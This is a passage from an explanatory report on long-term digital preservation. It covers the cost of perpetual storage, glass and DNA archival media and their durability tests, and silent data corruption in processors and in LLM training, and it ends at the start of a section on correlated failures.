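Replacing storage hardware forever has a finite total cost if prices keep falling at a steady rate. If storage costs c in the first year and the annual cost drops by a fraction g every year, the total is c/g. The British Library estimated a drop of 30 percent a year, so 3.3 times the first year's cost would pay for storage indefinitely. *Keeping Bits Safe* applied this to figures from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, where storing one petabyte in 2008 cost about $1.05 million a year on disk and $420,000 on tape. On that basis, a permanent extra copy would cost about $3.5 million on disk or $1.4 million on tape.

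The total depends heavily on g. If costs fall by 10 percent a year, permanent storage costs ten times as much as the first year, and if they fall by 3 percent, it costs 33 times as much. If costs stop falling, no finite sum is enough unless the money earns interest. An endowment that reliably earned 2 percent above inflation would need to start at 51 times the annual cost, and someone would have to manage it for as long as the archive lasted.

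Storage prices must stop falling at some point over centuries or millennia. A 30 percent annual drop sustained for 1,000 years would divide the price by about 10¹⁵⁵. If the drop ended after ten years, the archive would keep paying 2.8 percent of its original annual bill every year. The total would reach 31 times the first year's cost after 1,000 years and about 28,000 times after a million. Rosenthal, Rosenthal and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage*, argued that the 30-year fall in media prices would slow or stop, and simulated the effect on preservation costs. They noted that an expert panel had already called economic sustainability the field's major issue while prices were still dropping fast.

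Storing a small, important archive, however, would be fairly inexpensive. Even at San Diego's 2008 disk prices, Finnveden's 25 petabytes would cost about $26 million a year, which many governments could afford. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a society with AGI might be incredibly rich, in which case the cost would be a tiny share of its wealth.

The payments do have to continue without a long break, though. Rosenthal and colleagues write that paper "survives benign neglect well", whereas bits need continual care and therefore continual funding. Extra copies raise the bill, and with it the risk that someone will decide to stop paying. At Finnveden's loss rate of 0.1 percent a day, each site would last under three years on average, and ten years without repairs would leave only a 12 percent chance that any of the five copies survived. He considered that rate an overestimate for a careful operator.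 If each site lasted 20 years on average, the data would very probably survive a decade of neglect, but would have only about a 3 percent chance of surviving a century of it.

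## Can glass, DNA and other long-lived media replace regular copying?

Storage that could survive on a shelf without power or repairs would not need continued funding. Several companies and laboratories are trying to make such storage. The best documented attempt is Microsoft's Project Silica, which stores data inside glass plates.

### Writing with a laser and reading with a microscope

A Silica plate is 12 centimetres square and two millimetres thick. The writing machine focuses a laser on a point inside it and fires pulses shorter than a trillionth of a second. The glass absorbs the light only at the focus, where it is intense enough, so each pulse alters a tiny spot and leaves the glass above and below unchanged. Engineers call the spot a voxel, a three-dimensional pixel. The laser fires ten million times a second as its beam sweeps across the plate, which can hold hundreds of layers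 of voxels.

*Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes two kinds of voxel. One kind, the birefringent voxel, is an elongated void that stores data in the direction it points. One laser pulse opens the void, and a second stretches it in a direction set by the light's polarisation (the direction in which its electric field vibrates). The void can point in any of eight directions, so each voxel stores three bits. The first pulse can have any polarisation, so the research team splits each pulse in two and uses one part to finish a voxel while the other starts the next. These voxels form efficiently only in fused silica, a very pure glass that few suppliers make.

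A phase voxel needs only one pulse, which changes how much the glass slows light. The pulse's energy determines the size of the change, so four energy levels give two bits per voxel. Phase voxels also form in borosilicate, which Microsoft Research's *Project Silica’s advances in glass storage technology* describes as the ordinary glass of cookware and oven doors. As either kind of voxel forms, the glass gives off a little light, which the machine uses to adjust the laser's power as it writes.

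To read a plate, an automated microscope photographs one layer at a time. Older machines needed three or four cameras to measure the direction of birefringent voxels, but phase voxels need only one. Neighbouring voxels blur into each other, so a machine-learning model estimates each voxel's value, and an error-correcting code fixes the model's mistakes. The team counts a read as successful only if it recovers every original bit. One of the paper's referees pointed out that the idea of storing data in glass with lasers is about 30 years old. The team replied that its contribution was a complete system that encodes, writes, reads and decodes data.

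### Which figures belong to which glass

The two kinds of glass have different capacities and writing speeds. The filling times below are the capacity in bits divided by the speed.

| | Fused silica | Borosilicate |
|---|---|---|
| Voxel | Birefringent | Phase |
| Layers | 301 | 258 |
| Usable capacity of a plate | 4.84 terabytes | 2.02 terabytes |
| Writing speed, one beam | 25.6 megabits a second | 18.4 megabits a second |
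| Time to fill a plate, one beam | 17.5 days | 10.2 days |

The team also wrote to borosilicate with four beams at once and reached 65.9 megabits a second, fast enough to fill a plate in 2.8 days. Press reports often combine this speed with the capacity of the other glass. Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026), a press release, gives 65.9 megabits a second and 4.84 terabytes as the speed and capacity of one system. It also describes the plate as 12 square centimetres, but a plate 12 centimetres square has an area of 144 square centimetres.

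The Project Silica team's write speed of 65.9 megabits a second is about eight megabytes a second, not the hundreds Rosenthal credits them with in *Microsoft's Project Silica* (DSHR's Blog, 2026). Simulations suggest that 16 or more beams could write at once without overheating the glass. At the same speed per beam, 16 beams would fill a borosilicate plate in 17 hours.

Writing speed hardly matters for a small archive. One beam could write the 50-kilobyte charter from the earlier table in about a fiftieth of a second. The two-terabyte AI model would just fit on one borosilicate plate. A ten-petabyte national archive would need about 5,000 plates, and a single four-beam machine would take 38 years to write them.

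Microsoft has no Silica product. Black (2026), who directed the Silica research, told a Library of Congress meeting in March that it had run from 2017 to 2025 and was complete (*Project Silica*). Black said the laser was the only remaining obstacle to a commercial system. Microsoft Research says it is still considering what it has learned from the project.

### From an oven to 10,000 years

Nobody can wait 10,000 years for a result, so engineers heat the medium to make it decay faster. Heat-driven decay usually follows the Arrhenius equation,

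k = A × e^(−E/k_B T),

where k is the rate of decay, T is the absolute temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, A is a constant for the material, and E is the activation energy, the energy needed to set off the change. It is the same exponential that governs how long a magnetic grain keeps its direction. The lifetime is inversely proportional to k, so its logarithm plotted against 1/T makes a straight line. An engineer measures lifetimes at several high temperatures, draws the line and extends it to the temperature of the shelf. Ecma International's *ECMA-379* (2007) uses the same method for optical discs.

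The Silica team heated phase voxels in borosilicate glass to between 440 and 500 °C. Rows of voxels bend light at particular angles, and this light weakens as the voxels fade, so the team could measure the decay without decoding any data. According to the passages Rosenthal quotes, extrapolating from these measurements gave a lifetime of more than 10,000 years at 290 °C, and longer at room temperature. Nature Asia's press release reported this minimum as a maximum, "up to 10,000 years".

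A small change in the slope of the line makes a large difference over such a distance. The lifetimes in this example are invented:

| Lifetime at 500 °C | Lifetime at 440 °C | Activation energy | Predicted lifetime at 290 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 hours | 10 days | 3.0 electronvolts | 12,000 years |
| 10.2 hours | 10 days | 2.5 electronvolts | 1,400 years |

A difference of less than five hours in one oven test changes the prediction almost ninefold. Testing more samples at more temperatures narrows the uncertainty, but it can't show that the line stays straight at temperatures nobody has tested. At 20 °C, the first row of the table would give a lifetime of more than 10²⁸ years, which only means that heat would not be what destroyed the voxels.

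The paper's lifetime estimate leaves out mechanical stress and chemical corrosion. Glass breaks, and water slowly attacks its surface, so the data could be lost sooner than the estimate suggests. The test also cannot show whether anyone will still have a device to read the glass. A future engineer would need a good microscope, a description of how the voxels represent bits, the error-correcting code, and either the machine-learning model or another way to separate blurred voxels. One referee was fairly optimistic about this, because reading is much simpler than writing. *Direct-Readout Optical Archival Storage in Fused Silica Using QR Microstructures* describes an attempt to simplify reading further by writing patterns like the square barcodes that phones scan.

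### Writing a file in DNA

DNA stores information as a sequence of chemical units called bases, which come in four types, A, C, G and T. Each base can therefore represent two bits. If A stands for 00, C for 01, G for 10 and T for 11, the byte for the letter c, 01100011, becomes CGAT.

To store a file in DNA, a computer cuts it into short pieces, adds an index number and some error correction to each, and translates each piece into a sequence of bases. A synthesis machine then chemically builds many identical strands of each sequence. Current chemistry limits strands to roughly 150 to 200 bases (Matange, Tuck and Keung, 2021, *DNA stability*). If each strand carries 110 bases of data, a gigabyte needs 36 million different strands before error correction.

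To read the file, a laboratory copies chosen strands many times with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) and sequences the copies. Software compares the readings of each strand to remove mistakes, arranges the strands by index number, and rebuilds any missing ones with an erasure code.

The Library of Congress puts DNA's storage density at about nine terabytes per cubic millimetre, some 45,000 times that of Silica's fused-silica plates. DNA sequencers are also unlikely to disappear while medicine depends on them, but a reader would still have to know how the bases represent bits.

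The main obstacle to DNA storage is the cost of writing. Blocks and Files' *DNA Data Storage* puts this at about $100 a megabyte, more than 2.5 million times the cost of tape. At that price, the charter would cost $5, a million-line program $4,000 and the AI model $200 million. By these figures, DNA would still cost at least 250 times as much as tape if it became 10,000 times cheaper, although the article suggests that a 1,000- to 10,000-fold reduction would bring it to only two or three times the price of tape. Retrieval can take hours or days. Investors have put about $1.4 billion into the field since 2012, nearly 80 percent of it into two companies that mainly make DNA for biologists. One of them, Twist Bioscience, spun off its storage division in May 2025 as Atlas Data Storage, with $155 million in funding.

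### How quickly stored DNA decays

Water is the main threat to stored DNA. It can detach a base from a strand, and the strand then tends to break at that point. Oxygen also damages bases and can make strands bond to each other, which blocks copying and sequencing. Matange and colleagues estimate that about 6 percent of 200-base strands lose or oxidise a base in a year at room temperature, whether the DNA is dried or in solution. Laboratories slow the damage by drying the DNA and sealing it in a material that keeps out water and air, such as tiny particles of silica.

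The figures below come from studies that Matange and colleagues reviewed.

| Condition | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerated, frozen or dried | Nearly all recovered after about two years | Measured |
| 40 days at 25 to 45 °C | 80% recovered in silk, 20% unprotected | Measured |
| 30 minutes at 100 °C | 80% recovered in a protective capsule, 0.05% dried and unprotected | Measured |
| Fossils | Half-life of about 500 years for a 242-base strand | Estimated from fossils |
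| In silica, room temperature | Lasts 20 to 90 years | Extrapolated from 60 to 70 °C |
| In silica, 9.4 °C | Lasts 2,000 years | Extrapolated from 60 to 70 °C |
| In silica, −18 °C | Lasts over two million years | Extrapolated from 60 to 70 °C |

Some researchers have decoded complete files from heated samples, which tests data recovery as well as chemical decay. But the long lifetime estimates depend on the Arrhenius line staying straight, and Matange and colleagues warn that some kinds of decay may not speed up with heat as modelled. If, for illustration, an unknown process broke one strand in 10,000 each year at any temperature, an oven test lasting a few weeks would not detect it, but it would limit the half-life to about 6,900 years even at −18 °C. Matange and colleagues recommend that laboratories start real-time studies lasting a human generation or more.

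Encapsulating DNA also cuts its storage density by a factor of ten to 100, because even the best silica particles in one review were only about 3.4 percent DNA by weight. Some DNA is lost each time somebody opens the particles to read it.

### Why ancient DNA is a poor guide

Promoters of DNA storage often mention DNA from very old remains. Matange and colleagues estimated the limit for recovering any DNA from natural samples at about 400,000 years, and warned that some older finds were probably modern contamination. In *A standard method and metric for measuring the media durability claims*, Landsman (2025) cites a more recent recovery of two-million-year-old DNA from Greenland, but adds that nobody will store digital data in fossils.

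A biologist can identify an animal from a few surviving fragments of DNA, especially mitochondrial DNA, which may have hundreds of copies in every cell, and can compare those fragments with the DNA of living relatives. A DNA archive needs nearly all of its 36 million different strands, because there is no similar file that could be used to fill the gaps.

With a half-life of 500 years, about one strand in 1,000 is intact after 5,000 years. An archive that began with ten copies of each strand would by then have lost every copy of about 99 percent of its different strands. If it had begun with 10,000 copies of each, it would have lost only about 2,000 of the 36 million different strands, and an erasure code could rebuild those. But after 10,000 years the larger archive would also have lost about 99 percent, so a thousand times as much DNA delays that loss by only 5,000 years. Living cells avoid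 this limit by repairing and copying their DNA, which an archive in a sealed vial can't do.

### A standard test, and a vial for 2276

Companies that sell DNA containers need a fair way to compare their claims. SNIA's *DNA Stability Evaluation Method for DNA Data Storage Containment Systems* (2024), a standard from a storage industry association, defines the half-life as the time by which half the strands in a container have at least one break. Testers put samples in incubators at three or more temperatures, at least 10 °C apart, and repeat the test at 50 and 75 percent relative humidity. At each temperature, they take samples at least four times and count the intact strands with PCR, which does not copy broken ones. They then calculate a breakage rate at each temperature and extend the Arrhenius line to 25 °C. If k is the rate of breaks per base and n is the number of bases in a strand,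 the half-life is ln 2/(nk), so doubling a strand's length halves its half-life.

The standard measures the survival of molecules and does not cover data recovery. It also leaves early losses out of the half-life. In its worked example, a tester prepares 100 units of DNA, has 75 after loading the container and 50 after a day at 85 °C, and only then starts to calculate the long-term rate. The tester must report the loading loss separately.

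SNIA also recommends a real-time test but does not require one. If the DNA in a container has a half-life of ten years, 87 percent of the strands should be intact after two years, which a laboratory can check. With a half-life of 1,000 years, 99.86 percent would be intact, which a laboratory would struggle to distinguish from no decay.

The most prominent trial of DNA storage so far comes from the Library of Congress, which began a feasibility study after a request from Congress in 2024. Coltellino, who leads the work, reports in *Full Circle* (2026) that the Library contracted the University of Washington to examine what the technology would require. Together they copied some of the Library's collections into synthetic DNA and sealed it in a metal vial about as long as a pencil eraser. The vial can hold one gigabyte (Artdaily, *Library to add cutting-edge molecular data storage device carrying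 digitized collections*, 2026). Its contents include Thomas Jefferson's draft of the Declaration of Independence and 1890 recordings in Passamaquoddy, a Native American language.

The Library of Congress made the vial for a time capsule in Philadelphia that is to stay shut until 2276. According to the Library's *America's Time Capsule*, the casing also contains a chip with decoding instructions. The Library says synthetic DNA lasts thousands of years, but the capsule needs it to last only about 250. Even if the half-life were only 50 years, 3 percent of the strands would still be intact in 2276. An archive that started with 1,000 copies of each strand would have about 30 of each left, probably enough to read everything. The Library calls the project limited in scope and continues to keep its digital collections on conventional storage.

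Temple University (2026) reports that, in a smaller project, outside researchers recovered the text of the Diamond Sutra, a Buddhist scripture, from DNA with no errors. This shows that people other than those who wrote such an archive can decode it, but not how long it will remain readable.

### Crystals, ceramics, film and metal

Other media are at various stages between laboratory and market. *Digital Preservation Storage Media Requirements* (Tadic, 2026), by the head of a digital preservation company, lists hard disks, flash and two families of tape as the storage media available to large organisations in March 2026. The media below are either not on that list or too small to compete with those that are.

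**"5D" crystals** are plates of fused silica with voxels much like Silica's birefringent ones. The five dimensions are three of position and two further properties of each voxel. *Dynamic Phase and Polarization Modulation Using Two-Beam Parallel Coding for Optical Storage* gives an example in which four polarisation angles and two pulse lengths make eight combinations, or three bits. SPhotonix, a company marketing the technology, presented it to the Library of Congress in March 2026 (StorageNewsletter, 2026). The company's claims of great durability, like Silica's, apply to the glass rather than to a complete archive.

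Another company, Cerabyte, uses a laser to make patterns in a thin ceramic coating on glass. TechRadar's *Own a piece of storage history* describes its samples from late 2025 as gigabyte-scale prototypes. In July 2026 the company was still advertising a talk about its "vision", according to StorageNewsletter's *Cerabyte Unveils “The Missing Tier” to Address AI’s Long-Term Data Storage Challenge* (2026). On 19 October, its marketing chief, Kunze (2026), is due to present the results of writing a feature film to the ceramic and reading it back with an industrial microscope and a makeshift decoder from CERN. A successful readback would be useful evidence that an outsider can build a reader.

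Photographic film is a much older medium. Piql, a Norwegian company, prints data on it as patterns of tiny dots and stores reels in a former coal mine on the Arctic islands of Svalbard, where the cold slows chemical decay. Film can also hold ordinary text, so the same reel can include instructions for decoding the dots.

Etched metal can hold information without digital encoding. The Long Now Foundation's Rosetta Disk is a small nickel disc with thousands of pages of text about the world's languages, which anyone with a good microscope can read. This method would be far better suited to preserving a charter than an AI model. DOTS, from the American company Group 47, stores digital data on a metal alloy. The Library of Congress' *Designing Storage Architectures for Digital Collections* (2026), the agenda for the March meeting, lists DOTS, Silica, Cerabyte, SPhotonix and Atlas under "Developments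 and the Future".

### What a durable medium would change

Rosenthal admires Silica but expects it to fail in the market. Its lasers will become cheap only if they sell in large numbers, and he thinks the archive market is too small to create that demand. In 2021, tape sales were about $0.5 billion, compared with $28 billion for hard disks. The most likely customers are cloud companies, which already use tape routinely and would hesitate to entrust their archives to a competitor's technology. In *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (DSHR's Blog, 2026), he reports the view of two IBM researchers that nothing will replace tape, disk and flash within ten years. Rosenthal, who unlike IBM doesn't sell tape systems, largely agrees.

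Interest rates make the problem worse, because durable media cost more at the start and save money later. Suppose storage costs the same every year and a buyer could earn 5 percent above inflation on the money. Costs after the first 100 years then make up less than 1 percent of the total present value, so the buyer would pay less than 1 percent more for storage that lasts forever than for storage that lasts a century.

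Someone with a longer horizon might pay anyway, but would get only part of an archive. Rosenthal's broader objection is that, as with disks, the rest of the system fails too. Tadic makes the same point as an archivist, asking how anyone would know without regular checks that the data was written correctly or hadn't changed. Black, however, lists "no copying, scrubbing" among the advantages of glass. Checking a plate once, right after it is written, would catch writing errors. Later checks would still find broken, missing or mislabelled plates, but could be much less frequent than checks of disks. Tadic also says preservation "can't be 'store and ignore'" because she expects file formats to become obsolete while the medium is still good. Archivists would then have to find the affected files, convert them and write new plates.

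The objection is correct for archives that have custodians, but durable media help most when the custodians disappear for a while. The table compares the earlier case, five unrepaired copies on ordinary storage that each last 20 years on average, with five copies on glass that each last until an accident, such as a fire, destroys them. It assumes that each site has an accident once in 1,000 years on average, independently of the other sites.

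| Years of neglect | At least one ordinary copy survives | At least one glass copy survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | Over 99.999% |
| 100 | 3% | 99.999% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 90% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.02% |

A file on glass could survive the collapse of one institution, or of several in succession. But even on a medium that never decayed, it would probably not last 10,000 years unattended, because accidents would eventually destroy every copy. If somebody visited the five sites once a century and replaced any lost plates, it would take about 13 million years on average for all five copies to be lost in the same century. Data on ordinary hardware has to be moved about 20 times a century. So glass could make copying rare, but somebody would still have to replace lost plates, and would need a working laser writer or an equivalent each time.

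Safeguard code benefits less from long-lived media than a charter does. A plate might hold a perfect master copy for centuries, but a computer still has to load the code into ordinary memory and run it on a processor, and neither the memory nor the processor is built to last that long.

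## What happens when the processor itself makes undetected errors?

A glass plate or a tape can sit untouched for years, but everything a custodian does with its data goes through a processor, including copying files, computing checksums, comparing copies, making repairs and converting formats. The three-byte file from earlier contains the word "can" and has a checksum of 306. If a processor changes "can" to "ban" while converting the file and then computes a new checksum, the result is 305. Every later audit will also get 305, so no audit will detect the error. A processor may also store "can" correctly but add up its bytes to 305, and then every audit will report damage in an undamaged file.

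### A storage system that wrote the wrong tags

Rubrik's *When a CPU Instruction Lies* (2026) describes a case of the second kind, which took the company, a backup provider, more than a year to explain. Rubrik encrypts stored data with a method called AES-GCM. The processor first scrambles the data with a secret key, then uses the key and the scrambled data to compute a 16-byte tag, which works like a checksum. When someone reads the data, the software recomputes the tag and refuses to decrypt anything if the two tags differ.

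Starting in April 2024, a small percentage of the stored data would not decrypt, including some of the keys needed to read other data. Engineers went through the code line by line and found several bugs, but none that could have caused the failures. They then made the live system decrypt each key twice, once right after encrypting it and once after saving it and reading it back. About two months later both tests failed, so the damage had happened before the key reached storage. The tag was wrong, but the rest of the encrypted key looked normal.

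Within any one period, all the failures came from a single machine. The cloud provider retired suspect machines before the engineers could examine them, but in mid-2025 the engineers isolated one. Three cryptographic libraries failed on it, and the failures stopped when the software avoided the processor's special instructions for cryptography. The engineers traced the fault to one instruction, which multiplies binary numbers without carrying digits. A short program that repeated only this instruction produced an answer with one wrong bit on roughly its 19.7 millionth try. Another machine with the same model of processor gave correct answers, so the fault probably lay in one piece of hardware, although the cloud provider never established a definite cause.

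The storage system had saved each wrong tag exactly as it received it, so a checksum of the stored bytes would have matched. Rubrik could recover the data because the scrambled part was correct. Its engineers decrypted it without checking the tag, then compared the result with separate hashes that the system had also stored. If the fault had been in the first step instead of the second, the processor would have computed a correct tag from wrongly scrambled data. The tag would have matched, and the software would have returned the wrong data without an error.

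### Soft errors and faulty memory

Engineers distinguish two kinds of hardware error. In a soft error, a particle releases a burst of charge in a chip and flips a bit. The particle is often a neutron that a cosmic ray has knocked loose in the atmosphere. The chip is undamaged, and the next value it stores will be correct. The second kind comes from a defective chip, which makes mistakes repeatedly, though often only with certain numbers or at certain temperatures.

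Hardware defects appear to cause more memory errors than particles do. Google's *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, the field study with much higher error rates than Finnveden assumed, found an average of about five to 15 errors a day per gigabyte. However, only about 8 percent of memory modules had any errors in a year, and the researchers concluded that faulty hardware caused most of the errors.

Servers usually have ECC memory, which stores an error-correcting code with the data, typically eight check bits for every 64 bits. The code resembles Hamming's, with an extra parity bit that covers the whole word. One flipped bit makes the total number of 1s odd, and the other check bits show where it is. Two flipped bits leave the total even but still fail other checks, so the computer reports an error it can't correct. Three flipped bits make the total odd, so the computer may mistake them for a single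 flipped bit and "correct" a fourth bit that was fine.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) notes that ECC also can't detect errors that occur during a calculation. The computer makes the check bits when it stores a number, so if the processor has already calculated the wrong number, the check bits will match that wrong number.

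### Processors that keep miscalculating

A faulty processor can keep running and produce wrong answers, though programmers have long assumed that it will crash or stop. Google's engineers began to see such errors in about 2016. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) calls a core, one of the separate calculating units in a modern processor, "mercurial" if it passes the manufacturer's tests but later produces occasional wrong results. Such defects can affect one component of a core, so a small change to a program can make that program much more or less reliable.

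Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, reported on tests that Facebook, now Meta, had run on hundreds of thousands of machines. They warned that a processor's own error reporting does not capture these errors, which can take months to trace. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* explains one of them. Before decompressing a stored file, the company's software calculated the file's size and skipped the file if the size was zero. On one machine, core 59 always calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The software therefore skipped files that had contents, and rows were missing from the database that should have received them.

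The same core calculated 1.1⁵² correctly as 142, but for 1.1¹⁰⁷ it returned 32,809 instead of 26,854. The failures seemed random while the program ran on several cores at once. When engineers ran it as a single sequence of steps, core 59 failed consistently on particular values. They turned the calculation into a test, and more machines failed it.

Google has since published figures for its own fleet. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 5,000 in every million chips have manufacturing defects that factory tests miss and that show up at some point in the chip's life, compared with an industry target of 100 to 500. About 1,000 in every million chips cause silent corruption. That rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of machine, and newer generations were not clearly better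 even though manufacturers test them more. They consider these figures a lower bound because their tests miss some defective chips.

Testing chips before use would be the cheapest defence, but manufacturers consider more than a few minutes per chip impractical. Google's own tests of one widely used server model, run in the days before the machines went into service, found only 12 percent of the defective machines. Ten percent were found only by checks built into the services running on them. When Google sent selected chips back to their manufacturers, the manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in 36 percent of them.

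In Google's tests, the median processor of this kind produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. That is far too few to notice in ordinary use, but far more than soft errors would cause. In 2025, Meta reported about one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for soft errors. Meta tests every machine during maintenance, every 45 to 60 days, and runs much shorter tests alongside normal work. But no test can cover every possible input, and some chips start to fail only after months of use.

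Over long periods, even a small archive would use some defective processors. The data on a single server would pass through about 200,000 machines in a million years. If each machine had one processor and one in a thousand processors were defective, as Google estimates, about 200 of them would silently miscalculate.

### Errors in training become part of the original

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could store its values in an AI system. The system's weights would come from a very long calculation, since training a large language model can take thousands of chips weeks or months. At each training step, the computer measures the model's error on some examples (the loss) and calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce that error. Any mistake that remains in the finished weights becomes part of the master copy, and an archive that preserves the weights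 exactly will preserve the mistake too.

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*. They describe AEGIS, a system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that checks training calculations as they run. Most of these calculations multiply one grid of numbers by another, which the system can check with sums. For example, multiplying a grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives a grid with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). These rows add up to 41 and 93. A much shorter calculation gives the same totals from the row sums of the second grid, 11 and 15:

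- 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41
- 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

If the chip had produced 23 instead of 22, the first row would add up to 42 and the totals would disagree. AEGIS then repeats the suspect calculation while the chip is idle. Training programs often calculate the same intermediate results twice to save memory, so AEGIS also compares the two results.

In 35 million hours of work by GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, AEGIS found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. Its checks slowed training by 0.86 percent, and other methods later found one more faulty GPU. At this rate, a training run on 10,000 GPUs would have one incident about every eight days. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites similar figures from Google, which estimated one event every week or two while training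 its Gemini models, and Meta, which attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent corruption.

All 18 incidents came from lasting hardware faults that caused errors only intermittently. Engineers trained a small model 50 times on one faulty GPU with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. Another GPU passed every test after a reboot and failed again a month later. The chip maker's diagnostics, which take hours, identified only two of eight faulty machines. All eight had passed earlier screening, so their faults were probably unusually hard to detect. One of the eight had flipped a single bit in its memory, which ECC should have corrected but neither corrected nor reported.

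To see what such faults do to a model, Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using software that makes every healthy machine produce exactly the same result. The loss was nearly identical on all of them, but the weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily away from those on the healthy one. On one faulty machine, the weights matched exactly for 450 steps before drifting.

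A model can end up with different weights and still be as accurate. Ma and colleagues also gave an existing model further training on question-answering tasks, and most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. The models' answers differed no more than when a healthy machine received the training examples in another order. But on one task, a faulty machine's loss jumped near the end of training, and its model got every question wrong, while the healthy machine's model scored 91 percent. On two other machines the loss jumped earlier, and the models had time to recover. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of one bad machine in a large training run, because each of the affected models trained entirely on faulty hardware.

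Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately flipped bits during the training of three small models. Only flips in a number's exponent noticeably affected the loss. After 10,000 steps, the disturbed models were about as good as undisturbed models were after 6,000 to 7,000. With software that checked for abnormal changes to the weights and repeated the latest step whenever it found one, the models ended up as good as the undisturbed ones. The researchers flipped bits far more often than real faults would, so their results help explain how damage happens but can't be used to estimate how much to expect.

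A jump in the loss is not a reliable sign of lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted different parts of two small language models' calculations during training. Some errors caused a large jump in the loss that later training mostly undid. Errors in the "queries" and "keys", the numbers that determine how strongly each word affects the processing of the others, barely changed the loss at first. Yet among errors in the calculation of the model's output, they left the largest increase in loss at the end of training. The researchers therefore recommend calculating the queries and keys twice and comparing the results.

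### Hashes and repeated calculations

An end-to-end checksum can protect data that is supposed to stay the same, no matter which machine makes a mistake along the way. The custodian computes a hash when the file first arrives, keeps it separately, and checks the file against it after the last copy in any chain. Rubrik's separate hashes worked this way. But a hash can't correct a mistake made before the custodian computed it, and it can't check a format conversion.

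For conversions and other calculations, the custodian can do the work twice and compare the results. Repeating it on the same processor would catch a soft error, but core 59 at Meta would have got 0 for 1.1⁵³ both times. A second processor would almost certainly catch a fault like this. If one processor in a thousand is defective, both will be defective in only one case in a million, and even then the comparison would miss the error only if both made the same mistake. With a third processor, the custodian can take a majority vote and carry on without finding out which one is faulty. Mitra and colleagues point out that safety-critical systems already use duplicate and triple hardware, but that the extra energy, time and chip area required are high for ordinary computing. For a 50-kilobyte charter, the extra resources would be negligible.

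The hardware that counts the votes can also make mistakes. In 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann gave lectures on how to build a reliable computer entirely from unreliable parts. His design carries each bit on a bundle of wires and treats the majority value as the bit's value. It replaces each gate, the basic circuit that combines bits, with many gates working in parallel. After each operation, a set of voters restores the bundle, each taking three wires at random and passing on their majority value.

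Suppose 10 percent of the wires in a bundle are wrong and each voter makes a mistake 1 percent of the time. After one round of voting, 3.7 percent of the wires are wrong, and after two rounds 1.4 percent. The share then settles just above 1 percent. Voting keeps errors from building up as long as each voter's error rate is below one in six.

The redundancy required grows slowly. If errors are independent, the chance that most of N copies are wrong falls roughly as e^(−cN), where c depends on how reliable the parts are. A calculation with L operations then has a total risk of about L × e^(−cN). To keep this below some limit δ, the designer needs

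N = ln(L/δ) / c.

The number of copies needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of operations. Suppose, for simplicity, that each copy is wrong 1 percent of the time and the voters are perfect. Keeping the total risk of a wrong result below 1 percent then takes 11 copies for a million operations and 19 for a trillion. Voting daily on every bit of Finnveden's petabyte for a billion years would take about 3 × 10²⁷ votes, for which 41 copies would be enough. Real processors make far fewer mistakes, so engineers normally duplicate whole computers instead of individual gates. The result supports Finnveden's assumption that voting errors need not ruin long-term storage, but only if the errors are independent.

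### When every processor has the same flaw

Taking a majority vote among processors doesn't catch a design flaw they all share, however many are used. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. The answer to 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 is 1.33382, but every chip with the flaw gave 1.33374.

| Remedy | Soft error | One defective processor | Design flaw in every processor |
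|---|---|---|---|
| ECC memory | Corrects one wrong bit in memory and detects two | Cannot check calculations | Cannot check calculations |
| Repeating the work on the same processor | Detects it | Detects it only if the fault comes and goes | Usually fails |
| Repeating it on another processor of the same design | Detects it | Detects it | Usually fails |
| Repeating it on a different design | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it, unless both designs have the flaw |
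| Von Neumann's redundancy | Corrects it | Corrects it if the faulty parts are few and scattered | Fails |
| End-to-end hash | Detects changes to stored or copied data | Detects changes to stored or copied data | Detects changes to stored or copied data |

An end-to-end hash can detect corruption even when all the processors share a flaw, because it compares the data with its earlier state rather than one processor's calculation with another's. If the flaw changes a file during copying, the new hash will differ from the old one. If the flaw affects the hash calculation itself, all the machines will get the same wrong hash for an unchanged file. The custodian will notice only when a machine of another design gets a different hash, and somebody may then assume the file is corrupt and throw away good data.

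Comparing results from different processor designs works well for hashes, because two correct processors must agree on every bit. It is much harder for AI models, whose calculations involve rounding. In arithmetic that keeps three digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. Two sound processors that add numbers in a different order can therefore disagree. Ma and colleagues relied on calculations that healthy hardware would repeat exactly, as did Lei and colleagues. To compare an AI model's results across designs, engineers would have to either make both processors use the same order and rounding, which can make them much slower, or accept small differences that could hide a real fault.

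## Why do separate copies fail together?

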